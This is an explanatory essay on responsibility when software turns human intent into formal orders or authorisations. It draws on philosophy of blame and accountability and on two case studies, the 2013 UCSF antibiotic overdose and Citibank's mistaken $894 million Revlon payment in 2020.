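# Who is responsible when a tool turns human intent into a formal authorisation or specification

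## From a person's intent to a formal act, and what responsibility means

Formalisation means turning what a person wants into a formal artefact, which a machine or an institution will act on exactly as written. When a doctor wants a patient to have a painkiller, hospital software produces a medical order. When a customer wants to pay a supplier, a bank's system produces a payment instruction. Access rules, program specifications and signed purchase mandates are also formal artefacts. Some of the tools that produce them only apply fixed rules to form entries, while others use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to interpret ordinary sentences.

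The artefact a tool produces does not always match what the person meant, and the difference is the intent gap. By the time this gap causes harm, someone has usually clicked, signed or otherwise approved the artefact, and that person is the obvious one to blame. Whether she deserves the blame depends partly on what she could see and change, and partly on what the people who built and chose the tool knew. It also depends on what "responsible" means, since different people can be responsible in different senses of the word.

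### The six steps

The cases differ in their machinery but share one chain:

1. Intent: a person wants something to happen.
2. Instruction: the person says, types or selects something to express that wish.
3. Formalisation: the tool turns the instruction into a formal artefact.
4. Display: a screen or a document presents some version of the artefact.
5. Approval: a person, the approver, gives the artefact its force by a click, a signature or a sign-off.
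6. Execution: a machine or an institution acts on the artefact.

The approver need not be the person whose intent started the chain. For example, an assistant can draft a payment that a director signs. Usually one organisation, the tool maker, designs and supplies the tool, and another, the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, chooses it and uses it in its own work.

Computer scientists have formally defined parts of this chain. *Intent Formalization* (2026) defines its subject as the automatic translation of informal user intent into formal, checkable program specifications, which covers the first three steps for software. *Position* (2026), which argues against letting natural language fully replace formal languages, models a similar sequence: the output a user envisions, the task that output belongs to, the description in words, and the generated result. It treats the sequence as a Markov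 chain, so each step depends on earlier steps only through the one just before it. The result can therefore match what the user envisioned but left out of the description only by a good guess.

Real tools can improve the guess with information from elsewhere. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) describes a system that turns plain-language access requests into structured policies. Its translator consults a store of the organisation's users, services and the relations between them, so it can work out which service controls "the robot arm". But the store doesn't record what the requester had in mind. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) states the general limit that no program can check whether a formula matches the user's meaning, because only the user knows that meaning. A human therefore has to make the last comparison, which is the purpose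 of the display and the approval.

### The contractor folder

In an invented example, a manager types "contractors can read the project folder until Friday" into her company's access tool on a Wednesday. The tool writes a rule that specifies the group (contractors), the action (read) and the folder, but no end date. The rule appears above an Approve button, which she presses. The next Tuesday, a contractor whose work ended on Friday opens the folder and copies a client's price list.

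*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* gives two terms that identify the defect. A formalisation is sound if it admits only what the user intended, and complete if it admits everything the user intended. If I is the set of folder visits the manager means to allow and R is the set the rule allows, soundness is R ⊆ I and completeness is I ⊆ R. A correct formalisation needs both, so R = I. The manager's rule is complete because contractors can read the folder up to Friday, as she wished. It is unsound because R also contains every visit after Friday.

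A rule that expired on Wednesday night would have the opposite defect of being sound but incomplete. A contractor who cannot get in on Thursday complains within the hour, but hardly anyone calls the help desk to report that a door has stayed open.

Three distinct faults can produce an intent gap or let one through, and this small case has room for all of them.

An instruction is unclear if a careful reader could take it in more than one way. "Until Friday" is slightly unclear because access could end when Friday begins or when it ends. "Contractors" could mean the contractors on this project or everyone on the company's contractor list. If the tool had cut off access at the end of Thursday and a contractor had missed a deadline as a result, the manager's wording would be a good part of the explanation.

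No reading of "until Friday" means "for ever", though, so the tool mistranslated the sentence when it dropped the date. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes language models translating written policies into rules in the logic language Datalog, lists three ways a translator can fail: it may omit a clause, add a rule that the source text does not support, or misrepresent a condition. The folder rule is an example of the first. The software that enforces the rule cannot restore the date, because it receives only the rule.

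The manager also failed to check the rule in front of her before approving it. How bad that failure was depends on the display. If the screen showed "No end date", a glance would have been enough. If it showed a few lines of code without an expiry field, she would have had to notice that the field was missing. If the tool generated its summary from her original sentence instead of from the rule, the screen would show "until Friday" even though the rule never ends, and the most careful check of that screen would find nothing wrong.

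These faults can be hard to tell apart afterwards. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* notes that when a translated policy fails validation, the cause may be a translation error or an ambiguity in the source text, and that someone must revise the policy in either case. The cause matters far more for deciding who should answer for the leak than for repairing the rule.

### Senses of "responsible"

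The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsibility" has several meanings. *Hart on Responsibility* lists his four senses as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, where capacity is a person's general fitness to be responsible for anything. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, uses a similar list (role, causal, legal and moral) and the example of a guest who knocks over a vase at a party.

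A few more invented facts show how someone in the folder case can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose the tool maker's product team saw in testing that the translator dropped dates, and released it anyway. Suppose an administrator at the manager's company, whose job includes reviewing new access rules each day, skipped the review. And suppose the company has promised its client, by contract, to pay for any leak of the price list.

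Something is causally responsible for an event if it helped bring the event about. This does not require a mind. Tognazzini observes that people ask which weather patterns are responsible for a humid summer. The tool's faulty translation, the manager's click and the contractor's copying are all causally responsible for the leak. A person who is causally responsible may still be blameless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.

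Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, as caring for a child comes with being a parent. Here the daily review was the administrator's duty alone. A person who neglects such a duty can also become responsible, in the other senses, for what follows from the neglect.

Liability is a legal duty to bear a loss or pay for a harm. In the folder case it falls on the company, which must pay its client under the contract even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Criminal law can also impose liability without fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) cites the British offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without knowing it or having any reasonable way to know. The paper calls such convictions unjust. The usual defence of them is that proving what a defendant knew is slow, expensive and often impossible.

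Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which may ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from a fine to a damaged career. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He also argues that transparency is not the same as accountability, because a record can be public without any particular forum examining it.

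The manager will have to account for the leak, probably to her head of security. Her approval is in the log, but the log is weak evidence of what she understood. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) argues that when software developers approve code, the stored approval shows that a party with authority performed the act, but not what that party understood.

A person can also owe an explanation without being at fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a driver who runs into a parked car. The driver immediately owes the owner an explanation, even if the steering failed without warning on a well-kept car, and a good enough explanation averts blame. Similarly, the manager owes an explanation for her click, and that explanation may clear her.

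### Control and knowledge

A person is morally responsible for an act when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers usually say this requires control over the act and knowledge of what one is doing. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* illustrates both conditions with another broken vase. A visitor is not to blame for breaking the vase if a running child shoved them into it, because they had no control. Nor is a visitor to blame if they opened a door onto a vase that someone had just put behind it, because they did not know it was there and could not have been expected to.

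The manager had some control, since she could have declined to approve the rule. If the tool gave her no way to edit it and the contractors were waiting, declining would have been hard. The product team had more control, because it decided how the translator worked and when to release it.

Knowledge is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to be aware of four things: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to him. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he lacks the first kind of awareness. The manager is in the same position. She knows she is pressing Approve, but she believes she is granting access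 until Friday, so she does not know what she is doing under the description that matters.

Ignorance is a poor excuse, however, when the person is to blame for being ignorant. John might have walked past a conspicuous sign saying that the button activates the treadmill, much as the manager had the rule on the screen. Philosophers disagree about what follows. Zimmerman and Rosen, among others, argue that ignoring the sign is an act like any other, so John is to blame for it only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong, or if his ignorance resulted from an earlier wrong that he did knowingly. On this view, people must rarely be to blame for careless approval, since those who click from habit seldom think "I ought to be reading this".

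Opponents find that far too lenient. Their example is a babysitter who forgets which foods a child must avoid and serves one of them. She was not thinking of the danger when she served the food, but most people would still blame her. Some of these philosophers say that having the knowledge at the back of one's mind is enough for blame, and others say that having been able to find out is enough. A manager who knows that the tool makes mistakes, but does not think of it on Wednesday afternoon, looks much like the babysitter.

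The product team has never heard of this folder, but it knows that its translator loses dates. Some philosophers require a person to have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others accept a general expectation that someone might be harmed. If the general expectation is enough, the product team meets both conditions for responsibility more fully than the manager does, although only her name is in the log.

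### Inattention, gaps and crumple zones

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka separates two kinds of error in *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it. Approving the folder rule because the tool drafted it would be an error of commission. If the tool also flagged risky rules, and the manager took the absence of a flag to mean that all was well, that would be an error of omission. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes an earlier definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both: people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking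 for information.

Approval fatigue, a related problem with a different cause, is the decline in attention when a person must approve many things, nearly all of them harmless. The manager might thoroughly distrust the tool and still not read the fortieth rule of the day.

The common remedy is translation transparency, which means showing the approver the steps or the result of formalisation, for example by restating the rule in plain words. This gives the approver a chance to catch an error, but it does not settle whether she is to blame if she misses it. Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-to-App*, traced six attempts to build classroom software from plain-language briefs, and argue that making the stages of such a process visible does not by itself assign responsibility for them.

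Two further terms describe ways the assignment of responsibility can go wrong. A responsibility gap is a harm that someone ought to answer for, although no person seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced the idea for machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that states what the machine will do. The operator then answers for normal operation and the manufacturer for defects. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps changing its own behaviour in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. One of his examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, which is costly because he misses a meeting. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps are real.

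A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term, which appears in the title of a preprint she first posted in April 2016. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish was writing about public perceptions of fault, not legal liability, though she expected those perceptions to influence official reports. The manager would be a moral crumple zone if the company blamed the whole leak on her click and kept using the tool unchanged.

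Three questions arise when a tool produces an intent gap and a person approves the result. Who is responsible for the gap, and is the party who must explain it also the one who must pay and the one who deserves blame? Does the answer change if the tool displayed the artefact correctly before the approval? If the approver did not take in what the screen showed, is she excused because the tool maker and the deployer could have predicted that?

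## A hospital order that multiplied a dose: San Francisco, 2013

In 2013, Benioff Children's Hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets at once, though his doctor and his pharmacist both meant him to have one. He had come for a routine colonoscopy and already took the antibiotic at home. The tool that turned the doctor's intention into a medical order did so by multiplying two numbers, without interpreting any language.

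Most of the public record comes from Robert Wachter, a physician who ran the medical service at UCSF and told the story in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. He interviewed the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse. He calls the event a failure of systems, but he was also a senior figure at the hospital whose conduct is in question. The university has not disputed the central figures. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care in* (2015), an interview on its website, gives the dose as 39 pills, rounded up from 38½, when the correct dose was one.

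### How one tablet became 38½

The antibiotic, Septra, combines two drugs, and doctors measure the dose by the amount of one, trimethoprim. A double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, according to UCSF's dosing notes. The boy normally took one tablet twice a day, as Wachter explains in the Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

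Doctors often order children's medicines by body weight, and the doctor's first order was in milligrams per kilogram. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a review of the book, describes what came next. The pharmacist asked the doctor to change the entry so that the dose would be 160 mg. UCSF's *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals* suggests why: it gives 5 mg per kilogram for milder infections, with a ceiling of 160 mg, and for a boy of his size 5 mg per kilogram comes to about 192 mg. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams. The field was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software calculated:

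160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The weight in the first line is calculated from the number of tablets. Each tablet contains 160 mg, so an order for 160 mg per kilogram amounts to one tablet per kilogram of the patient's weight.

Accounts differ on why the field was set to milligrams per kilogram. Salber says that the hospital's system kept whichever unit the doctor had used last. EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, says that milligrams per kilogram was the default for children under 40 kg. Both could be true if the weight rule set the unit for the first order and the second order inherited it. In either case, the software set the unit for the number the doctor entered.

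Unlike the tool in the contractor example, which dropped part of the manager's sentence, the hospital's software expressed the doctor's entry exactly. "160" in a field marked mg/kg has one meaning. The intent gap arose earlier, because the doctor believed she was giving a different instruction from the one on her screen.

### What each person saw

After the doctor signed, an alert warned her that the dose was too high, and she overrode it. Wachter, quoted in EyeWorld, says she had dozens of unfinished tasks and took the alert for another nuisance. She was well placed to catch the error, because she knew what dose she had intended and only had to compare it with the order. But Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, a report of a talk by Wachter, notes that the alerts did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones.

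The order then went to the pharmacist, who worked in a cramped room with three colleagues while alerts came up on about every second medication. The pharmacist dismissed an alert too. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog, recalled that the pharmacist trusted the doctor as a good one who must be following some new protocol. That is hard to reconcile with Salber's account, in which the pharmacist had just asked for 160 mg and so knew what the dose should be. Seegert's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit fits better. The doctor's signature would also have suggested that she had made the correction.

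The order passed from the pharmacy to a $7 million dispensing robot. Wachter says a technician filling the same order by hand would probably have stopped halfway through the jar and asked what was going on. Technicians had no formal duty to question doses. The check existed because a person had to pour out the pills, so it disappeared when a robot took over that task. KQED's *Robots Are Now Handling Pills*, on the UCSF machines, describes counting pills as work that robots now seem to do better than trained pharmacists. That may well be true, and the robot did count this order correctly. Zablocki (2016), in *Understand How Digital Medicine Is Changing Health Care*, says the staff took the robot's accuracy as a reason to think there was no error.

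The nurse had been at the hospital for ten months, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), and that night she was filling in on a ward she did not know. The dose seemed large to her. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. UCSF often gives unusual medicines, and she wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. According to Salber, his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

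So the nurse relied on the barcode scanner. She scanned the first tablet, and the screen showed that 38 more were due. A barcode check compares the medicine in the nurse's hand with the order on file, so it can catch a wrong drug or a wrong count but not an error in the order itself. If she had given the boy the single tablet he needed, the scanner would have recorded a shortfall. She later told Wachter that "the system around me kept giving me signals that it was right".

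The boy swallowed them all. Zablocki's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) lists his first symptoms as anxiety, mild confusion and a tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. It reports that he had a seizure and stopped breathing about six hours after the dose. An emergency team revived him. He spent days in intensive care and suffered no lasting effects.

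Wachter counts five or six chances to stop the order. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in safety research in which every defence has holes and harm gets through when the holes line up. The image somewhat understates the hospital's problem because it suggests that the defences are independent. For illustration, suppose each of three people misses one bad order in ten. If they judge independently, all three will miss one in a thousand. If the second and third accept whatever the first has passed, they will still miss one in ten, and every bad order that gets through will carry three approvals. The nurse treated the earlier approvals as evidence about the dose, but nobody had compared the dose with what the boy needed.

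### How often clinicians override alerts

Overriding a warning about a 39-fold overdose sounds reckless. Whether it was depends on how the warnings usually turn out.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts*, published in January 2026, reports that clinicians' override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. It also cites evidence that decision-support software has cut medication errors in hospitals by as much as 81%, so the alerts are still worth having. It attributes the overrides to false alarms, which make overriding a habit that carries over to true alarms.

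A high override rate does not prove carelessness, however, since many of the overrides may be correct. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, published in October 2025, covers a much narrower warning, for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency departments and 52% in family and internal medicine. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken these painkillers before (845 of 1,412), but only about 4% for those who had not (37 of 949). They seem to have been judging, rightly or wrongly, that the earlier users could tolerate the drug, rather than dismissing the alerts unread.

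If clinicians do read alerts that are specific and fairly rare, the organisation that chooses which alerts to show has a good deal of control over whether anyone reads them. Some hospitals use that control before a system goes live. At Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, for example, staff from several professions evaluated and configured the alert software in advance (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*).

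### Five candidates for responsibility

The doctor typed the number and dismissed the alert, so she is causally responsible on any account. She also had control, because she could have reread the order. She did not know that she was ordering 6,160 mg, so the case against her has to be that she should have found out. The alert makes that case fairly strong, but it would be much stronger if the hospital had not shown her so many alerts that did not matter.

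The pharmacist's position is in one respect worse than the doctor's, because checking orders is a pharmacist's role, whereas for the doctor the check interrupted other work. This pharmacist also already knew the right answer. The nurse had the least information about the intended dose, yet she was the only one of the three to suspect a mistake. She looked for confirmation, but the instrument the hospital had given her for that purpose could not provide it. That counts in her favour, although some people would blame her more because she went ahead despite her doubt.

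The hospital chose how the units and alerts worked, and it assigned a nurse to an unfamiliar ward. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that a root cause analysis, the formal inquiry hospitals hold after serious errors, found numerous faults in the hospital's systems. The general danger was also public knowledge. In March 2013 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published Bokser's *A Weighty Mistake*, which discusses weight-based dosing errors in children and the complacency that computerised ordering can bring. Even a crude dose limit would have been enough to catch the boy's order, which was 19 times the highest oral dose in UCSF's paediatric table, 320 mg for severe infections.

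The software came from Epic, a large American supplier of medical records systems. Salber attributes the problem to how the system was configured for children's orders, which suggests the hospital was responsible. ALiEM's *Book Club Digital Doctor*, from a medical education website, attributes it to poor interface design, which suggests the maker was. Responsibility is hard to divide between them, because a customer can only choose among the settings a product offers, and a maker can say that the customer chose badly. In the UCSF interview, Wachter contrasts medical software with the cockpit of the Boeing 777, which pilots tested for thousands of hours while engineers sat behind them and watched. He thinks software makers should involve clinicians far more. Product liability law determines whether a maker must also pay for a harmful design.

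Errors of this general kind have happened many times. Grissinger, of the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, counted 889 medication-error reports in that state in the first half of 2016 that listed health information technology as a contributing factor. Order-entry systems were involved in 448 of them. The count does not show how many orders were correct, but a hospital or a software maker can hardly treat a bad order as unforeseeable.

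### Blame for slips and blame for recklessness

UCSF fired nobody, which is what the approach known in medicine as "just culture" would recommend. In the version associated with the engineer and lawyer David Marx, an organisation should console a person who makes a slip, coach a person who has drifted into a risky habit without seeing the risk, and punish only a person who knowingly disregards a serious risk. Entering 160 in the wrong unit was a slip, dismissing alerts unread was a risky habit that the hospital's own software had encouraged, and nobody was reckless.

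The argument for the approach is mainly practical. Punishing someone for a slip does not make the next person less likely to slip. *Medication Safety Technologies*, from the patient-safety trade magazine PSQH, says that blaming competent people leads staff to hide errors, so no one can learn from them. The UCSF case gives this some support. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all explained themselves to Wachter in detail, which they might not have done with their jobs at stake.

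Blaming the system for mistakes that anyone could make risks leaving no one accountable. Wachter partly shares this worry. He told Lean Blog about hospitals where staff cleaned their hands only half as often as they should, and where managers called this a system problem even though there were gel dispensers every three feet. He thinks people who choose to ignore a reasonable safety rule should face consequences.

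His examples don't cover the overdose, where the staff broke no rule so plainly. A better reply to the worry is that the excuse applies only to slips. The people who decided how the unit field would behave, and which alerts would appear, were not rushing between sick children at the time. They could test their decisions, watch the results and change them. PSQH's piece similarly argues that frontline staff should not be blamed for slips, but that it is somebody's fault if the problem goes unfixed. On this view, the people who configure and buy the software carry more responsibility than the staff who use it, even though the log records only what the staff clicked.

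In practice that person can be hard to identify. Wachter presents the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse as individuals, but the choice of unit as a property of the computer. A lawsuit may also tend to focus on the individuals. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts a question from Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, about doctors who supervise AI. She asked whether it is fair that the doctor is the one who gets sued after learning to trust a machine that was right the last twenty times. The UCSF doctor had learned that the alerts were usually wrong, and this left her just as exposed.

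Seegert reports that the hospital later changed its records system and internal processes, but does not list the changes. Wachter also wants hospitals to adopt a "stop the line" rule, which would let any staff member halt a process they doubt without fear of punishment. Such a rule would have helped the nurse. It would also have made it fair to expect more of her, because much of her excuse is that she did not feel she had permission to stop.

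## A bank payment three people approved: Citibank and Revlon, 2020

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money. Three people had reviewed the payment, and none of them saw a reason to doubt it. Unlike the nurse in San Francisco, they were explicitly responsible for stopping a bad payment.

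In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman of the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled that the lenders who had refused to return the money could keep it. The appeal court, the Second Circuit, set that ruling aside in September 2022. Its opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), repeats Furman's findings of fact almost word for word, and the two sides disputed few of them.

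### An interest payment entered as a full repayment

Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a large group of lenders in 2016 and did not have to repay it until September 2023. Citibank, the group's administrative agent, collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their share of this loan for a share of a newer one, and Revlon had to pay them interest up to the day of the exchange. For convenience, Revlon also decided to pay all the other lenders their interest to date.

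The bank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to enter this. The easiest, and perhaps only, method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, which made the software pay everyone's interest. The staff would then divert the principal, the $894 million that Revlon still owed, to a "wash account", an internal account for entries in which no cash leaves the bank. Afterwards they could rebuild the loan with the remaining lenders.

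The formal instruction therefore began as an order for a payment nobody wanted, and the team had to enter an exception to cancel most of it. Since most Flexcube transactions paid outsiders, the software wired out every payment unless the user overrode that default. The fields FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL controlled the override. Citibank instructed users in its internal manual to set all three to the wash account, but the team set only PRINCIPAL.

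The screen displayed the settings accurately but was a poor guide to their effect. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a screenshot on which the user has plainly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account, and calls the human error "all-too-understandable". Anyone who had not read the manual would have concluded that the principal was staying in the bank.

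### Three approvals, one belief

Citibank's "six-eye" rule required three people to review a payment of this kind. A "maker" entered it, a "checker" verified it, and Vincent Fratta, a senior manager, gave final consent as the "approver".

The maker built the transaction between 5.15 and 5.45 p.m. and told the checker by email that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker looked at the transaction, agreed, and passed the same description to Fratta. Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

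When the checker released the payment, a warning appeared with a prompt to continue: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." It gave no amount and did not distinguish interest from principal. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning was also true of the payment he intended, and he clicked YES. He would presumably have seen the same words and given the same answer if the team had set all three fields correctly. Unlike the doctor at UCSF, who overrode an alert that was right about her order, he could not tell from the warning whether anything was wrong.

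The three approvals failed together for a different reason from those at the hospital, where the later staff leaned on the earlier ones. Each person at Citibank could have studied the screen with full attention and still approved, because all three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough. A simple model shows why more reviewers would not have helped much. Let s be the chance that all the reviewers share a false belief about what the settings do. If they don't share one, let each miss a bad payment independently with chance m. The chance that n reviewers all pass a bad payment is then:

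s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

Suppose s is 5% and m is 10%. One reviewer would then pass 14.5% of bad payments, three would pass 5.1%, and ten would pass 5.0%. Extra reviewers compensate for individual slips, but no number of them brings the failure rate below s.

The bank's reviewers also came from one small team. According to FX News Group's *Citibank presents witness list in $900M payment error lawsuit*, Fratta supervised the checker. People who work that closely together can easily pick up the same wrong idea about what a field does.

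Showing the three approvers the amount would not have been enough. That evening the maker sent the checker screenshots with both $7.8 million and $894 million under the heading "Amount Paid". He noticed nothing wrong because he thought the larger sum had gone to the wash account. The earlier warning had given only a destination, and the screenshots did not make clear where the $894 million had gone. A message stating that about $902 million would leave the bank for 315 lenders would have contradicted what all three believed.

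The checker himself found the error the next morning during a routine reconciliation, which compares the money that moved with the money that should have moved. His evidence now came from the bank's cash movements instead of the settings screen, though he was no more independent of the team than he had been the day before.

Fratta first thought Flexcube was malfunctioning, and he told his team so in an email with the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work". During the day he learned that the software had worked as configured.

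### Whether the lenders could keep the money

Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million on the ground that Revlon owed the lenders that money. They had good reason to keep the money. The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because investors doubted that Revlon could ever repay it.

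Some statutes let consumers undo an input error, but Citibank relied on the general law of mistaken payments. In New York, a person who receives money by mistake must normally return it, unless they have since acted on the payment in a way that would make returning it unjust. Another exception, called "discharge for value", protects some creditors. New York's highest court adopted it in 1991 in *Banque Worms*. A company had told its bank to repay a loan of nearly $2 million that was due, then withdrew the instruction, but the bank paid anyway. The court let the creditor keep the money, reasoning that a creditor who receives money it is entitled to, and knows of no error, should be able to treat the payment as final.

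Furman applied the exception to the Revlon lenders. They were creditors who had received exactly what Revlon owed them and had misled nobody, and in his view they had no notice of a mistake. He thought it reasonable to assume that a payment matching the debt to the penny was deliberate, and unlikely that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had made an unprecedented error of nearly $1 billion. Errors on a similar scale were less rare than that suggests. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five mistaken wires of hundreds of millions of dollars each that had become public since 2014.

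The exact match is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Flexcube had represented the interest payment as a full repayment with an exception, so when the exception failed, the full repayment went through. This workaround made the error look deliberate, whereas a mistyped digit would probably have produced a sum that didn't match what any lender was owed.

One of the Second Circuit's two reasons for reversing was that *Banque Worms* protects a creditor who is entitled to the money, and these lenders were not entitled to repayment for another three years. Judge Park, who wrote separately, thought this point was enough to decide the case, according to the LSTA, a trade association for the loan market.

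The other reason was that the lenders had "inquiry notice". Under this standard, a person who knows of facts that would lead a prudent person to ask questions is treated as knowing what the answers would have been. The court counted four such facts:

- Citibank had sent no advance notice of a repayment, although the loan agreement required one.
- Revlon appeared to be insolvent. Nine of the ten managers had just authorised a lawsuit, filed the day after the payment, which put the company's shortfall at up to $1.71 billion.
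- Revlon could have bought back much of the debt on the market far more cheaply.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors in order to stop this same loan from falling due early.

Any of the ten managers could have found out whether the payment was a mistake with one telephone call to Citibank, but none of them called. They had nothing to gain by calling, because they would lose no money by not asking. The court therefore considered what a prudent investor would have done if they risked losing money by not asking. The lenders' honest belief that the payment was genuine did not help them.

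Judge Leval, who wrote the opinion, added an argument speaking only for himself. The exception as first formulated covers someone who intentionally pays a debt while mistaken about their "interests or duties". Citibank understood its duties and did not intend to repay the loan. Its only mistake was about what one box in Flexcube would do. On this reasoning, a payer who misjudges what they owe has a weaker claim to get the money back than one whose tool makes a payment they never intended. Neither side had raised the point and the decision does not rest on it, but it is the part of the opinion most directly relevant to intent gaps.

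### Who carried the loss

The Second Circuit described the cause as "a ministerial error in administering a computer program" and treated the error as Citibank's. The opinion mentions that the maker and the checker were employees of Wipro, an Indian company, and records what all three reviewers believed, but the ruling doesn't depend on either fact. The opinion does not name the company that supplied Flexcube or address whether keeping money inside a bank should require setting three fields. The dispute was between the payer and the recipients, and for that purpose the acts of the bank's staff, contractors and software all counted as the bank's.

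Carelessness did not count against Citibank either. The court quoted an 1873 decision under which a payer can recover "however negligent the party paying may have been in making the mistake". The legal test therefore concerned what the recipients should have noticed far more than what the bank's own reviewers should have noticed. If the lenders had qualified for the exception, though, Citibank could not have avoided the loss by showing that a contractor or a confusing screen was to blame. As the deployer, it was responsible to everyone outside the bank for the tool's output, and it could shift the loss only on grounds that concerned the recipients.

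Citibank was missing the money from the first evening. After the trial judgment, its parent company, Citigroup (2021), added $390 million to its reported expenses for the last quarter of 2020. Fox Business' *Botched Revlon deal forces Citigroup to take another $390M hit* links this charge to the ruling. Citigroup also told regulators that it now had a creditor's rights against Revlon, as Bloomberg's *Citigroup Restates Earnings After Writing Down Revlon Loan* reports. Those rights were a poor substitute for cash, and Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. The appeal court ruled less than three months later. By December, the bank had reached an agreement with all ten managers, and about three quarters of the mistaken payments had come back, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

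According to the National Law Review, lawyers began adding "Revlon" clauses to loan agreements while the appeal was pending. These clauses require lenders to return mistaken payments. *Erroneous payment clauses* (Wertman, 2025) reports that 88% of credit agreements contain one. The clauses protect the bank that makes the error, but only against parties who have signed them.

### Blame inside the bank, and the supplier

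Much less is public about what happened to the people involved. Bloomberg's *Citigroup Execs Tried to 'Lessen the Pain' of $900 Million Error* reports Fratta's testimony that the cause was human error and that he was "one of the humans responsible". He was testifying for a bank that was trying to prove it had made a mistake, so this is weak evidence of how blame should be divided. His manager, Vincent Farrell, testified that he had taken part in discussions of Fratta's performance. When the lenders' lawyer asked whether the bank was waiting until after the trial to fire a manager, Farrell answered "I don't know", according to Business Recorder's *Citigroup defends actions at trial over $900mn Revlon blunder* (2020). Neither report gives an outcome, and without one we cannot tell whether Fratta became a moral crumple zone.

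Some accountability reached senior executives and the bank itself. Bloomberg's *Citi Says Revlon Debacle Shows Loan Operations Need Overhaul* reports that the bank cited the incident when it rated two senior executives 3 for risk management, on a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 5 ("not effective"). American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* notes that the bank also had to explain the error to its regulators. Noonan (2021), in *Revlon error forces Citigroup to slash profits by $323m*, says the payment "may have contributed" to a $400 million fine in October 2020.

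The three reviewers share some of the blame, because the manual contained the right instruction and any of them could have looked it up. But the maker, the checker and the senior manager all held the same false belief about a routine tool, and the most likely explanation is how the bank trained them. That is a reason to blame the bank, as the tool's deployer, more than any one of them.

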